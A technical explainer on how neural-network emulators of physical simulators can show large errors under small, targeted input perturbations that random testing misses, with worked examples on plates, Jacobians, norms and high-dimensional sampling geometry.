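# How neural-network emulators of simulators fail on small input changes that random sampling misses

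## Simulators, emulators and how an emulator is normally tested

A neural-network emulator is a fast model that reproduces the output of a slow scientific simulator. Much of the literature calls it a surrogate model. Scientists and engineers train one on a modest number of simulator runs, then use it instead of the simulator, usually because their problem requires thousands or millions of runs. They now use emulators in place of programs that compute the bending of structures, the flow of heat and fluids, and the weather.

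The usual test of an emulator is its average error on randomly drawn inputs. An emulator can pass that test and still go badly wrong after a small input change in a particular direction. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Robust deep neural network surrogate models with uncertainty quantification via adversarial training*, claimed that such changes can sharply increase a network's error and that ordinary random testing seldom finds those directions. For one network that predicts the bending of a plate, the mean squared error rose about sixteenfold. Their concern was accuracy in everyday scientific use, where inputs vary because materials and measurements vary. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, studied the special case of deliberate tampering for a model of a nuclear heat exchanger, assuming that an intruder can alter the sensor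 readings the model receives.

### What a simulator computes, and why it has to run so often

A simulator is a numerical program that turns a description of a physical situation into a prediction. It can be written as a function F that maps an input x to an output F(x). The input can include material properties, boundary conditions or initial conditions. A simulator only approximates nature, but emulator researchers treat F(x) as the correct answer for x.

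A square plate is clamped along all four edges, and a load presses on it. The stiffness of real material varies from place to place, so the input is a field, with a stiffness value at every point. The output is also a field, the displacement, which is the distance each point moves under the load. A system of partial differential equations links the two, and no formula solves it for an arbitrary stiffness field. Luo and Kareem (2019), in *Deep convolutional neural networks for uncertainty propagation in random fields*, solved it with the finite element method, which cuts the plate into small squares and replaces the differential equations with a large set of algebraic ones. They refined the grid until the answer stopped changing. The displacement at the centre was 2.3318 on an 8×8 grid and 2.3470 on both a 64×64 grid and a finer one. On the 64×64 grid, the input is a list of 4,096 stiffness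 values and the output is a list of 4,096 displacements.

Nobody knows the stiffness of a real plate at 4,096 places, so an engineer can at best describe it statistically. Luo and Kareem treated the logarithm of the stiffness as a smooth random field, in which neighbouring points have similar values and distant points can differ. To find how much the displacement varies as a result, Monte Carlo uncertainty propagation repeatedly draws a random stiffness field, runs the simulator and records the displacement. The recorded displacements give estimates of the mean, the spread and the whole distribution.

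The error of a Monte Carlo average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so each further correct digit takes a hundred times as many runs. JCGM (2008), the joint committee behind the international guides on measurement uncertainty, advises that a million runs will often give a 95% interval whose length is correct to one or two digits. If one run takes a minute, a million take almost two years. For models that may be too slow for this, such as finite element models, the committee suggests a crude alternative, which is to make 50 or 100 runs and assume that the output follows a bell curve. With a fast emulator, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Three Dimensional Natural Convection* (2018) notes, the number of samples is practically unlimited.

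### How researchers build and test an emulator

An emulator is a second function, written F̂, that has the same inputs and outputs as F but needs much less computation per evaluation. In a neural-network emulator, F̂ is a long chain of simple operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers run the simulator on inputs drawn from the distribution of interest and store the results. An optimisation program then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the stored ones, which usually means that the mean squared error is small. This error is the sum of the squared differences between the two outputs for each run, averaged over the runs.

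Luo and Kareem made 1,024 training runs for the plate and trained a 21-layer network. They tested it on another 200 inputs, drawn from the same distribution but not used in training. This is called held-out testing and is the standard check in the field. One of their scores was R², the share of the variation in the simulator's output that the emulator reproduces, where 1 is perfect. It reached 0.967 with 64 training runs and nearly 0.99 with 512. They also estimated the mean and variance of the displacement from 100,000 random stiffness fields, once with the simulator and once with the emulator. The largest difference between the two sets of estimates was less than 10%.

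Held-out testing is a sensible check for that purpose, because a mean over 100,000 outputs hardly changes if a few of them are wrong. It is a weaker check when someone relies on the emulator's output for one particular plate.

Gaussian processes and polynomial chaos expansions can also serve as emulators. A Gaussian process interpolates between simulator runs and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, while a polynomial chaos expansion writes the output as a sum of polynomials in the random inputs. Both work well with a handful of inputs but become unwieldy with thousands. A general polynomial of degree two has 15 coefficients with 4 inputs and about 8.4 million with 4,096. *A survey of unsupervised learning methods for high-dimensional uncertainty quantification* (2022) still lists very large input dimensions as an unresolved problem for polynomial chaos. In *Deep UQ*, Tripathy and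 Bilionis (2018) attributed the difficulty to the "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of points needed to explore a space thoroughly grows exponentially with its dimension. One remedy is to compress the input field into a few numbers first. Luo and Kareem objected that the standard compression keeps only the field's mean and covariance and ignores the output.

Researchers prefer neural networks for inputs of this size because they accept the whole field and, in practice, reach good average accuracy after about a thousand simulator runs. Smooth random fields resemble one another and vary in far fewer than 4,096 independent ways, so these runs cover the typical cases but leave most of the surrounding 4,096-dimensional space empty.

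Many recent emulators are neural operators. An ordinary network for the plate takes exactly 64×64 numbers, but a neural operator treats its input and output as functions. The same trained model can therefore take the stiffness field sampled on a 64×64 grid or a finer one, and give the displacement at any points the user chooses, as *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) describes. Roy and colleagues worked with four models from this family. Each predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 points from 102 numbers that describe the conditions in the heat exchanger, with a held-out error between 1.3% and 1.5%.

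### Gradients, norms and budgets

The gradient of a function with a single output is the list of its derivatives, one for each input, and it determines how a small change in a particular direction affects the output. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₂, the gradient at the point (1, 2) is (2, 3). A small increase in x₁ therefore raises f by about twice that increase, and a small increase in x₂ raises f by three times that increase. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase. A step of length 0.01 along (2, 3) raises f by about 0.036, whereas a step of the same length at right angles to it leaves f almost unchanged.

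A function with several outputs has one gradient for each output, and the Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are these gradients. If we add a second output, x₁x₂, to the example, the Jacobian at (1, 2) has the rows (2, 3) and (2, 1). The plate's Jacobian has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or almost 17 million entries. Each column shows how the whole displacement field responds when one small square is made slightly stiffer.

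A norm measures the size of a change. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The maximum norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. For the change (0.03, −0.04), they are 0.05 and 0.04. The two norms can differ much more in high dimensions. Adding 0.1 to every stiffness value of the plate gives a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 6.4. Adding 6.4 to only one value gives the same Euclidean norm but a maximum norm 64 times as large.

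A perturbation is a change added to an input, and a test's budget is the largest perturbation size it allows. The effect of a budget depends on the norm used to measure size. A budget of 0.1 in the maximum norm lets a tester change every stiffness value by up to 0.1 in either direction, while the same budget in the Euclidean norm allows far less total change. In *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, Yifei Sun describes the allowed inputs as a ball around the original input, with the budget as its radius.

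### Average error and worst-case error

The emulator error at an input x is the difference between F̂(x) and F(x). Perturbing the input usually changes the simulator's output too, so the emulator's output at the perturbed input has to be compared with the simulator's new output. Held-out testing estimates the average error over the input distribution. The worst-case error is the largest error over all the inputs that a test allows.

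A low average is compatible with a terrible worst case. Suppose an emulator is wrong by 0.1% on nearly every input and by 50% on one input in 10,000. Its average error is

0.9999 × 0.1% + 0.0001 × 50% ≈ 0.105%,

which is barely distinguishable from an emulator with no bad inputs at all. Someone who tests it on 1,000 held-out inputs has a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power 1,000) of drawing none of the bad ones. Squaring the errors gives the bad inputs more weight, and the true root-mean-square error is 0.51%, about five times the typical error. But that helps only if the test set happens to contain a bad input. If the bad share is one in a billion, no held-out test of practical size will reveal it.

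The error for a single plate is itself usually an average over the plate's points, so an error confined to one of the 4,096 points shrinks by a factor of 64 in the root mean square. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) warns more generally that a small root-mean-square error over a field can coexist with large errors in the physical quantities that matter for a decision, such as a peak temperature.

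Wade and Teferra (2026), in *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, measured the gap between average and largest error on a heated square whose heat source depends on four random numbers. They trained several networks and tested each on 1,500 held-out inputs. One of them, a DeepONet (a common design of neural operator), had a mean relative error of 0.56%, but its largest error was 211 K, when the largest temperature rise in the problem was 409 K. Part of this contrast arises because the relative error divides by absolute temperature. The edges of the square are at 700 K, so an error of several degrees is small in relative terms. The gap is still large when both errors are measured in kelvin. The best network on the same data had a largest error of 29 K, 15.6 times its mean error.

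The largest of these errors occurred on extreme inputs, with temperatures outside the range of the training set. Each input had only four numbers, so 1,500 random draws were enough to include some of these extremes. The inputs that concern Zhang and Li are harder to find because they lie close to ordinary ones in a space of thousands of dimensions.

*Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (2026) measures this gap directly for 750 trained models, dividing each model's worst error over a fixed set of stress tests by its error on ordinary held-out data. In the invented example above, that ratio would be nearly 500 if the stress tests included a bad input and about 1 if they did not. The worst error in any finite set of tests is only a lower bound on the true worst case.

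More training data does not reliably close the gap between average and maximum error. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, fitted a network to a function of one variable using 1,000 random samples. The average error was 0.0028 and the maximum was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large. They also proved that if the unknown function is itself a neural network of a standard type, guaranteeing an error below a given level at every input takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables and with the depth of the network. This holds for any training method and any way of choosing the samples. With 15 input variables and 7 layers, guaranteeing an error of at most about one part in a thousand can take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. A guarantee on the average squared error needs a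 number of samples that grows only polynomially with the number of input variables.

*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) extends the argument to neural operators. In their setting, the best guaranteed bound on the root-mean-square error falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of samples, the same rate as Monte Carlo. They found that the worst-case error can't be guaranteed to fall as any inverse power of the number of samples, however small the power.

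Both results concern guarantees over a whole class of functions, some of them extremely jagged. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that extra knowledge about the function, such as that a polynomial approximates it well, can make accuracy at every input achievable. The function for a clamped plate is much less jagged than the worst in their class, and the theorems do not imply that its emulator must fail somewhere, so whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

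## Telling emulator error from a real change in the simulator's answer

Much of the work on small, harmful input changes comes from image classification. In *StablePDENet*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a famous case in which a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for people to see. The altered photograph still shows a panda, so the correct answer stays the same and any change in the network's answer is an error.

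A small perturbation to an emulator's input usually changes the simulator's output too, so the correct answer doesn't stay fixed the way a classifier's correct label usually does. Nguyen and Raff (2018) drew this contrast for regression (predicting numbers instead of categories) in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*. If an emulator's output jumps after a small perturbation, the jump may be an error or the correct response to the new input, and we can't tell which without knowing how the simulator responds.

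### Three quantities that a search can maximise

Let x be the original input, δ the perturbation and ‖·‖ a norm. Studies of this failure maximise one of three quantities:

- the output change, ‖F̂(x + δ) − F̂(x)‖, which compares the emulator at the perturbed input with the emulator at the original input;
- the fixed-reference error, ‖F̂(x + δ) − F(x)‖, which compares the emulator at the perturbed input with the simulator at the original input;
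- the emulator error, ‖F̂(x + δ) − F(x + δ)‖, which compares the two programs at the same perturbed input.

Sun labels them L1, L2 and L3. Only L3 measures emulator error, because it is the only one that compares the emulator and the simulator on the same input.

Output change is a popular measure because calculating it needs no simulator. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the usual justification, using a network that adds colour to images. The true colours are generally unknown, so the paper treats the network's output on the original image as close enough to the truth and looks for the perturbation that changes that output most. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression has no formal definition of an adversarial attack, and also uses the largest deviation in the output. Roy and colleagues maximised the output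 change for their heat-exchanger models.

A stored data set has one simulator output for each input, which makes the fixed-reference error the natural one to use. Zhang and Li used the stored outputs to search for perturbations of the plate, then reran the finite element program at each perturbed input and reported the emulator error there. Huang and colleagues also searched with the fixed-reference error and scored with the emulator error. This procedure is sound because an error measured against the simulator's new output is a valid lower bound on the worst-case error, however the tester found the input. But searching with the fixed-reference error may miss inputs where the emulator error is larger.

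A study that reports the change in the emulator's output as the damage is harder to interpret. By the triangle inequality, this change differs from the emulator's error at the perturbed input by at most the simulator's own response, ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, plus the emulator's error at the original input. Suppose the emulator's output moves by 40% and its original error was 1.5%, both as shares of the same output norm. The emulator's error at the perturbed input is then at least 37.5% if the simulator's output moves by at most 1%, but it could be zero if the simulator's output also moves by 40%.

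A well-posed equation has exactly one solution, which depends continuously on the input. This guarantees that the simulator's response shrinks to zero along with the perturbation, but it doesn't limit the response to a perturbation of a given size. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) argue in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* that the response must be small because their equation is well posed, yet their perturbations reached 30–60% of the input's typical peak. Their measurements don't depend on this argument, since they reran the solver at the perturbed inputs. Zhang and Li do rely on a similar assumption when they train a more robust emulator, because they pair each perturbed plate with the original plate's displacement.

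Huang and colleagues measured how the simulator and an emulator each responded to a perturbation for four equations, and divided each response by the size of the perturbation. The emulator was trained to satisfy the equation itself, without stored simulator runs. The last column of the table gives the size of the difference between the two responses.

| Equation | Simulator's response | Emulator's response | Mismatch |
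|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (temperature spreading along a rod) | 0.113 | 9.64 | 9.63 |
| Poisson (steady field produced by a source) | 0.0084 | 9.72 | 9.71 |
| Burgers (simple fluid model with steep fronts) | 0.328 | 1.64 | 1.38 |
| Helmholtz (standing waves under a driving force) | 0.0143 | 0.0140 | 0.0035 |

In the heat and Poisson problems, almost all of the change in the emulator's output was error, so that change alone would have been a good estimate of the error. In the Burgers problem, the simulator's response was a fifth the size of the emulator's. In the Helmholtz problem, the two responses were almost equal in size, but the output fields changed shape in different ways. This produced a mismatch a quarter of that size, which comparing only the sizes would have missed.

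### Perfect, constant and bifurcating cases

If an emulator F̂ exactly matches a very sensitive simulator F, the emulator error is zero for every perturbation. The output change and the fixed-reference error, however, both equal the simulator's own response, which may be very large. As Sun points out, a tester who relied on either of them would reject a perfect emulator.

Roy and colleagues prove that an emulator with accurate values and derivatives inherits the simulator's sensitivity, and they conclude that accuracy itself brings vulnerability. That follows if vulnerability means a large change in output. But the same accuracy protects against emulator error, because two functions with nearly equal values and derivatives stay close together after a small step.

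Huang and colleagues came close to the perfect case by moving the Helmholtz problem towards a resonance, where a small force produces a large wave. The largest possible response per unit of force rose seventeenfold, from 0.031 to 0.528. Their best emulator reproduced 97% of this sensitivity, and its error rose only from 2.7% to 3.0% when they perturbed the force by up to 10%. This was not a worst-case test for that emulator, because they had chosen the perturbations to target a different one. But the targeted emulator's error also rose only slightly, from 17.7% to 18.7%. This is probably partly because the search tried to increase the fixed-reference error. Near a resonance, an easy way to do that is to excite the real resonance, which both the emulator and the simulator reproduce.

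An emulator that gives the same output for every input is perfectly robust if robustness is measured by output change, which is always zero. Its fixed-reference error is also the same for every perturbation, so a search cannot find one that increases it. But its emulator error can be as large as the simulator's response allows. Training an emulator to respond less to its inputs moves it towards this useless model.

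Emulator error is harder to tell from a real change when the simulator is near a bifurcation, a point at which the set of possible outcomes changes. For example, a straight column under a growing load reaches a point where it can buckle left or right. Just beyond that load, a tiny crookedness x determines which way it buckles. Suppose the simulator outputs +1 (right) when x is positive and −1 (left) when x is negative, but an emulator switches at x = 0.001 instead of 0. The original column has x = −0.002, so both programs output −1.

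A perturbation of 0.0025 brings x to 0.0005, where the simulator gives +1 but the emulator still gives −1. The emulator error is therefore 2, the largest possible, while the output change and the fixed-reference error are both zero. A perturbation of 0.004 brings x to 0.002, where both programs give +1. The emulator error is then zero, and the output change and the fixed-reference error are both 2.

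Better training can narrow the band of inputs where this kind of error occurs, but it can't remove the error completely. Neural-network emulators are normally continuous functions, so an emulator that goes from −1 to +1 must pass through 0 somewhere, and its error there is at least 1. The error is real, but an engineer who knows the crookedness only to within 0.005 can't rely on the simulator's answer for this column either. A useful test therefore reports both the emulator error and the change in the simulator's answer.

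### The direction in which error grows fastest

The error map, E(x) = F̂(x) − F(x), is the emulator's output minus the simulator's. Its value at the current input is the current error, e, and its Jacobian, H, is the emulator's Jacobian minus the simulator's. A large emulator Jacobian is harmless if the simulator's Jacobian matches it.

For a small perturbation, the new error is approximately e + Hδ. Its squared length is

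‖e + Hδ‖² = ‖e‖² + 2(Hᵀe)·δ + ‖Hδ‖²,

where Hᵀ is the transpose of H, with rows and columns exchanged, and the dot is the ordinary dot product. If δ is ten times shorter, the middle term becomes ten times smaller and the last term a hundred times smaller. For short enough steps, only the middle term matters. A dot product with a vector of fixed length is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so squared error grows fastest along Hᵀe. (With a budget in the maximum norm, the best small step instead changes every input by the full budget, each with the sign of its entry in Hᵀe.)

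Each entry of Hᵀe corresponds to one input and is large when changing that input pushes the outputs further in the direction they are already wrong. Sun measures local robustness by the length of this vector, ‖Hᵀe‖, and calls it the Jacobian-error metric. A small input change of Euclidean length ε can increase half the squared error by up to about ε‖Hᵀe‖.

A more familiar choice is the leading singular direction of H, which is the direction of δ that makes ‖Hδ‖ largest for a given length of δ. A step in this direction changes the error vector the most, but the change may be perpendicular to the existing error or may even cancel part of it.

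An example with two inputs and two outputs shows the difference. Let

F(x₁, x₂) = (17x₁, x₂) and F̂(x₁, x₂) = (20x₁ + 0.1, 2x₂ + 1).

The error map is (3x₁ + 0.1, x₂ + 1). At the input (0, 0), the error is e = (0.1, 1), and H has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). The leading singular direction is (1, 0), because a step in x₁ moves the error vector three times as far as an equal step in x₂. But Hᵀe = (0.3, 1) is 73° from that direction and points mostly along x₂, because the second output already has a much larger error than the first, and increasing x₂ makes that error larger.

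The squared error starts at 1.010. A step of length 0.01 raises it to 1.031 along Hᵀe but only to 1.017 along (1, 0). For steps longer than about 0.2, the term ‖Hδ‖² is large enough to reverse the order. After a step of length 1, the squared error is 4.8 along Hᵀe and 10.6 along (1, 0).

Searches on the other two quantities follow different directions. A search on output change moves along (1, 0), where the emulator's output changes by 20 times as much as the input, but 17 of that 20 is a real change in the simulator's output. The gradient of output change is zero at the original input, so this search needs a small random step before it can begin. A search on fixed-reference error uses the emulator's Jacobian in place of H and starts along (2, 2), at 45° to both axes.

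Hᵀe often differs from the leading singular direction. In Sun's tests on the Burgers equation, the two were typically about 72° apart. They coincide when most of the current error lies along the output direction that H amplifies most.

The Jacobian-error metric can also miss sensitivity to small input changes. Where the current error e is zero, Hᵀe is zero too, however large H is. If e were (0, 0) in the example, the metric would be zero, but a step of 0.01 in x₁ would still create an error of 0.03. Emulators often fit their training inputs closely, so a low value at those inputs is weak evidence that small changes are safe. The leading singular direction is a better guide there.

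### Substitutes for the simulator during a search

A search on emulator error needs a new simulator run at every step, and following Hᵀe also requires the simulator's derivatives. In Sun's tests on fluid flow, one simulation took 4,000 time steps, and calculating its derivatives means storing or recomputing the intermediate states. Researchers therefore look for substitutes that need less computation.

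One substitute for running the simulator on a perturbed input is to use its output for the nearest input it has already run. Adesoji and Chen (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*, did this for the Burgers equation and for Darcy flow, the seepage of fluid through a porous material. Their emulator took a thinned-out version of each input field, but the simulator needed the full field, so they could not run it on the perturbed inputs. Instead they generated 5,000 random fields for Burgers and 10,000 for Darcy, found the one closest to each perturbed input, and used the simulator's output for that field as the reference.

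Comparing the emulator's output with the nearest stored simulator output again gives the two programs different inputs. If the emulator runs at x + δ and the stored run used input b, the measured difference is the emulator's true error plus F(x + δ) − F(b), the change in the simulator's own output between the two inputs. For example, suppose the simulator is F(x) = 10x, with stored runs at 0, 1 and 2. At an input of 1.4, the correct output is 14, but the nearest stored output is 10. The test therefore measures an error of 4 for a perfect emulator and no error for one that wrongly gives 10.

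Adesoji and Chen acknowledge that a perturbed input can be very different from its closest stored field. Adding more fields may not help much, because the stored fields are smooth and a search can produce jagged perturbations. As the budget grows, the perturbed inputs tend to move away from all the stored fields, and the apparent error can rise even for a perfect emulator. In their results, the mean squared error rose faster than the budget for Burgers and Darcy, but more slowly than the budget for a fluid-flow problem in which they ran the simulator directly. They named the exact reference as one possible reason for the slower rise. The steep rises for Burgers and Darcy are therefore poor evidence about the emulator.

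The equation residual can be computed without running the simulator. The tester substitutes the emulator's output into the governing equation and measures the difference between the two sides. Huang and colleagues used this residual to find perturbations during training. For a linear equation Au = Ba, with input a and solution u, the residual is A times the emulator error. The size of the error is therefore at most the size of the residual times the norm of the inverse of A, and that norm can be large.

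In their Helmholtz problem, residuals of the same size can correspond to very different errors. The force is a sum of ten sine waves. Near the resonance, a residual of size 1 corresponds to an error of 0.53 in the third wave but only 0.0011 in the tenth, about 470 times less. A search for the largest residual can therefore find fine ripples that hardly affect the answer and miss a much larger error in the resonant wave.

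For nonlinear equations, Huang and colleagues obtain a similar bound only if the emulator's output is already close to the true solution. The buckled column shows why a condition like this is needed. Buckling left and buckling right both satisfy the equations of equilibrium, so an emulator that predicts the wrong side can have a residual of zero. Sun also notes that many emulators of time-dependent systems predict only the final state. Without the states at neighbouring moments, the tester can't calculate the rate of change needed for the residual.

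If a tester can run the simulator but can't get its derivatives, Sun's fallback is to run it at every step and treat its output as constant when choosing the next direction. In the two-input example, the search would start along (2, 2) instead of (0.3, 1). The errors it reports are genuine, but the search may take longer to find the worst inputs, or may miss them.

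## Why random sampling misses the sensitive directions

A tester without derivatives can randomly perturb an input, run the emulator and the simulator on it, and record the error. With enough tries, the tester will find any failure that fills some volume of the input space. In thousands of dimensions, this can take billions of tries, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the sensitive one.

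### One output

Suppose the emulator and the simulator each output a single number, such as the displacement at the centre of the plate. Let g be the gradient of the emulator error, which is the emulator's gradient minus the simulator's. A small perturbation of length ε changes the error by ε|g| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the perturbation and g. The change is largest when the perturbation points along g, where it equals ε|g|.

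If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along g, the first component of a random unit vector is cos θ. The squares of the vector's d components add up to 1, so by symmetry each square is 1/d on average. The root-mean-square size of cos θ is therefore 1/√d, and a random perturbation typically changes the error by ε|g|/√d.

For the 64×64 stiffness field, d is 4,096 and √d is 64, so a typical random perturbation is about 89° from g and changes the error by 1.6% of the maximum.

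Taking the best of many random directions helps little. The best of 1,000 typically reaches 5.3% of the maximum, and the best of a million reaches 7.8%. In high dimensions, cos θ closely follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d, so a tenth of the maximum is 6.4 standard deviations from the mean. The probability that a random direction gets that far, with either sign, is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A tester would need 7 billion draws on average, which would take more than 13,000 years at one simulator run a minute.

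Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the square-root law for linear classifiers, which label an input according to its side of a flat surface. They also trained one to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. In the worst direction, a perturbation of average length 0.08 changed the label, but random perturbations had to be 0.97 long, about 12 times as long, before 1% of them did. The predicted ratio is 28/2.33, or 12.0, because the images have 784 pixels, whose square root is 28, and the top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. For colour photographs of aeroplanes and cars, with 3,072 numbers each, the measured ratio was about 23.5 and the predicted one is 23.8.

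The ratio of the worst output change to the typical one depends on the norm. In the maximum norm, the worst small step changes every input by the maximum allowed amount, ε. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin show in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that this step changes the output by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. If a tester picks the signs at random, the typical change is ε|g|. The worst change is 64 times the typical one if all 4,096 entries of g are equally large. If only one input matters, the two are equal, and the first random draw produces the worst change.

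Independent draws also waste information, because the tester keeps only the best one. Suppose the tester instead measures the change in error along 41 random, mutually perpendicular directions, then combines them into one step, weighting each direction by its measured change. With m directions and d input dimensions, such a step reaches √(m/d) of the maximum change in error. Here d is 4,096, so 41 directions reach a tenth of the maximum, which would take 7 billion independent draws.

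Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the same law for classifiers whose decision surface (the boundary where the label changes) is flat or gently curved. They tested it on four image networks by searching random subspaces for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. Even in subspaces with 1% of the full number of dimensions, these perturbations were on average only 4–10% longer than predicted.

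### Many outputs

When the output is a whole displacement field, each output's error has its own gradient, and these gradients are the rows of the matrix H from the previous section. A perturbation δ changes the error vector by Hδ.

The typical size of this change follows from an identity used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Let s be a vector whose entries are +1 or −1 at random. The average of ‖Hs‖² is the sum of the squared entries of H, or ‖H‖_F² (the squared Frobenius norm), because the cross terms cancel on average. Since s has length √d, a random perturbation of length ε produces a mean squared change of ε²‖H‖_F²/d.

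The worst perturbation lies along the leading singular direction and changes the error vector by εσ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of H. The ratio of the worst change to the typical one is therefore

√(d/r), where r = ‖H‖_F²/σ₁².

The number r is the stable rank of H. It is 1 if H responds to only one direction, and k if H responds equally to k perpendicular directions and to no others. For the plate, the ratio is 64 when r is 1, 10 when r is 41, and 2 when r is 1,024. If H stretches all 4,096 directions equally, the ratio is 1 because no direction is worse than any other.

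*Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes that rotating the axes leaves the stable rank unchanged, but that multiplying by another matrix can bring it as close to 1 as desired. Rescaling the inputs is one such multiplication, so the stable rank is meaningful only after the tester has decided how to compare changes in different inputs, such as stiffness and temperature.

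Two emulators with the same stable rank can also differ in how much their most sensitive directions contribute to the result of a random test. Suppose the first emulator multiplies a perturbation by 10 in each of 42 directions and doesn't respond in any other. The second multiplies by 10 in one direction and by 1 in the other 4,095. Both have a stable rank of about 42, and in both a random perturbation typically produces about a tenth of the worst change. The 42 sensitive directions produce all of that response in the first emulator, but the single most sensitive direction produces only 2.4% of the mean squared response in the second. If the second emulator stopped responding in that direction, the random test would give almost the same result.

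The stable rank describes how far the error vector moves, not how much the error grows. If the emulator already has an error e, the growth of that error depends on the single direction Hᵀe, so the one-output result applies. For small enough steps, the worst growth is √d times the typical change in the error's size, whatever the stable rank, and half of all random perturbations reduce the error.

Roy and colleagues calculated a related number for their four heat-exchanger models. They took the length of each column of the emulator's Jacobian, which measures how strongly the whole output responds to one input, and divided the square of the sum of these lengths by the sum of their squares. The result is k if k inputs matter equally and the rest not at all. The averages for the four models were 1.0, 4.4, 31 and 32, out of 102 inputs.

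These figures count sensitive inputs, not sensitive directions. A model with one output that responds equally to all 102 inputs would score 102, although its stable rank is 1. The figures also describe the emulator's whole response, part of which is correct, rather than its error. With 102 inputs, the worst change can be at most about 10 times the typical one. The model that scored 1.0 responds almost entirely to one input, so varying the inputs one at a time would reveal it within 102 runs.

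### A theorem and an experiment on image classifiers

The results so far concern the size of a change. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, asked how often random noise crosses a nearby decision surface. Suppose the surface is flat and lies at distance ε from an input with n numbers. If a tester draws a perturbation uniformly from a ball of radius δ around that input, where δ is at least ε, the probability of crossing the surface is at most

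½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a fixed ratio of δ to ε, this bound falls exponentially with n. If the noise radius is ten times the distance to the surface, the bound is 30% for 100 inputs and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 4,096. Sutton and colleagues extend the result to curved surfaces whose slope is limited.

They also tested trained networks on four sets of images. For each correctly classified image, they calculated the direction in which the network's loss grows fastest, tried 256 step lengths along it, and recorded the shortest step that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii 2, 5 and 10 times that length. An image counted as a random failure if any of the 2,000 changed its label.

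The table gives their results for test images. The last three columns are shares of the images on which the gradient search succeeded. For the first three data sets, the percentages are medians over several two-class problems.

| Images | Numbers per image | Gradient search succeeds | Random, radius 2× | Random, radius 5× | Random, radius 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
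| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 150,528 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Random noise succeeded least often on the images with by far the most input values, as the geometry predicts, although the networks and tasks also differed. But it succeeded far more often than the theorem's upper bound for a flat surface at the recorded distance. For CIFAR-10 at radius 10×, that bound is about 10⁻⁷ per draw, or 0.02% for 2,000 draws, whereas Sutton and colleagues measured 40.57%.

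Much of this discrepancy probably comes from the recorded distance, which is only an upper bound on the true distance to the surface because the search tried one direction per image. If the surface were flat but lay at 63% of the recorded distance, 2,000 draws at radius 10× would have about a 40% chance of crossing it. Curvature may account for some of the rest. The theorem explains why random noise is so much less effective than a search, but it does not reliably predict a trained network's actual failure rate.

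Sutton and colleagues found that adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 training images barely reduced the networks' susceptibility to the gradient search and made the networks much less accurate.

The theorem applies to an emulator if the tester sets an error tolerance, such as 10%, and treats the inputs where the emulator's error equals that tolerance as the decision surface. If the whole failure region lies beyond a flat surface at distance ε from the original input, the same bound holds, and random samples are even less likely to hit a small pocket of failures. They are more likely to hit a failure region that bends around the original input.

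The classifier experiment differs from an emulator test in two ways. First, a classifier's predicted label stays the same until the perturbation crosses the decision boundary, so an unsuccessful draw gives little information, whereas an emulator's error changes a little with every draw, and a tester can use those changes to estimate the worst-case error. Second, an emulator test takes more computation per draw. Sutton and colleagues could assume that the correct label stayed the same, so each draw took one evaluation of a fast network. Each draw in an emulator test needs a new simulator run, so 2,000 draws around a single input can take more runs than the whole training set.

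### When random sampling works

When there are few inputs, random sampling easily finds directions close to the most sensitive one. For the heated square, which has four random inputs, the worst change is only twice the typical one, and 39% of random directions produce a change at least half as large as the worst.

Random sampling can find failures in any number of dimensions if they fill a reasonable share of the input space. If the share is 1%, a test of 300 independent draws has a 95% chance of hitting at least one failure, whether there are four inputs or 4,096.

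Random sampling also works when typical inputs are already very close to failure. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which two classes of input touch at the decision surface, with no gap on either side. The chance that random noise changes a label then stays above a fixed positive level, however many dimensions there are. For a single flat surface, a random perturbation has about a 16% chance of crossing if the distance to the surface is 1/√d of the perturbation's length, which is 1/64 for the plate. A tester can put typical inputs this close to failure by setting the tolerance just above the emulator's usual error, but will then mostly find errors that are slightly larger than usual.

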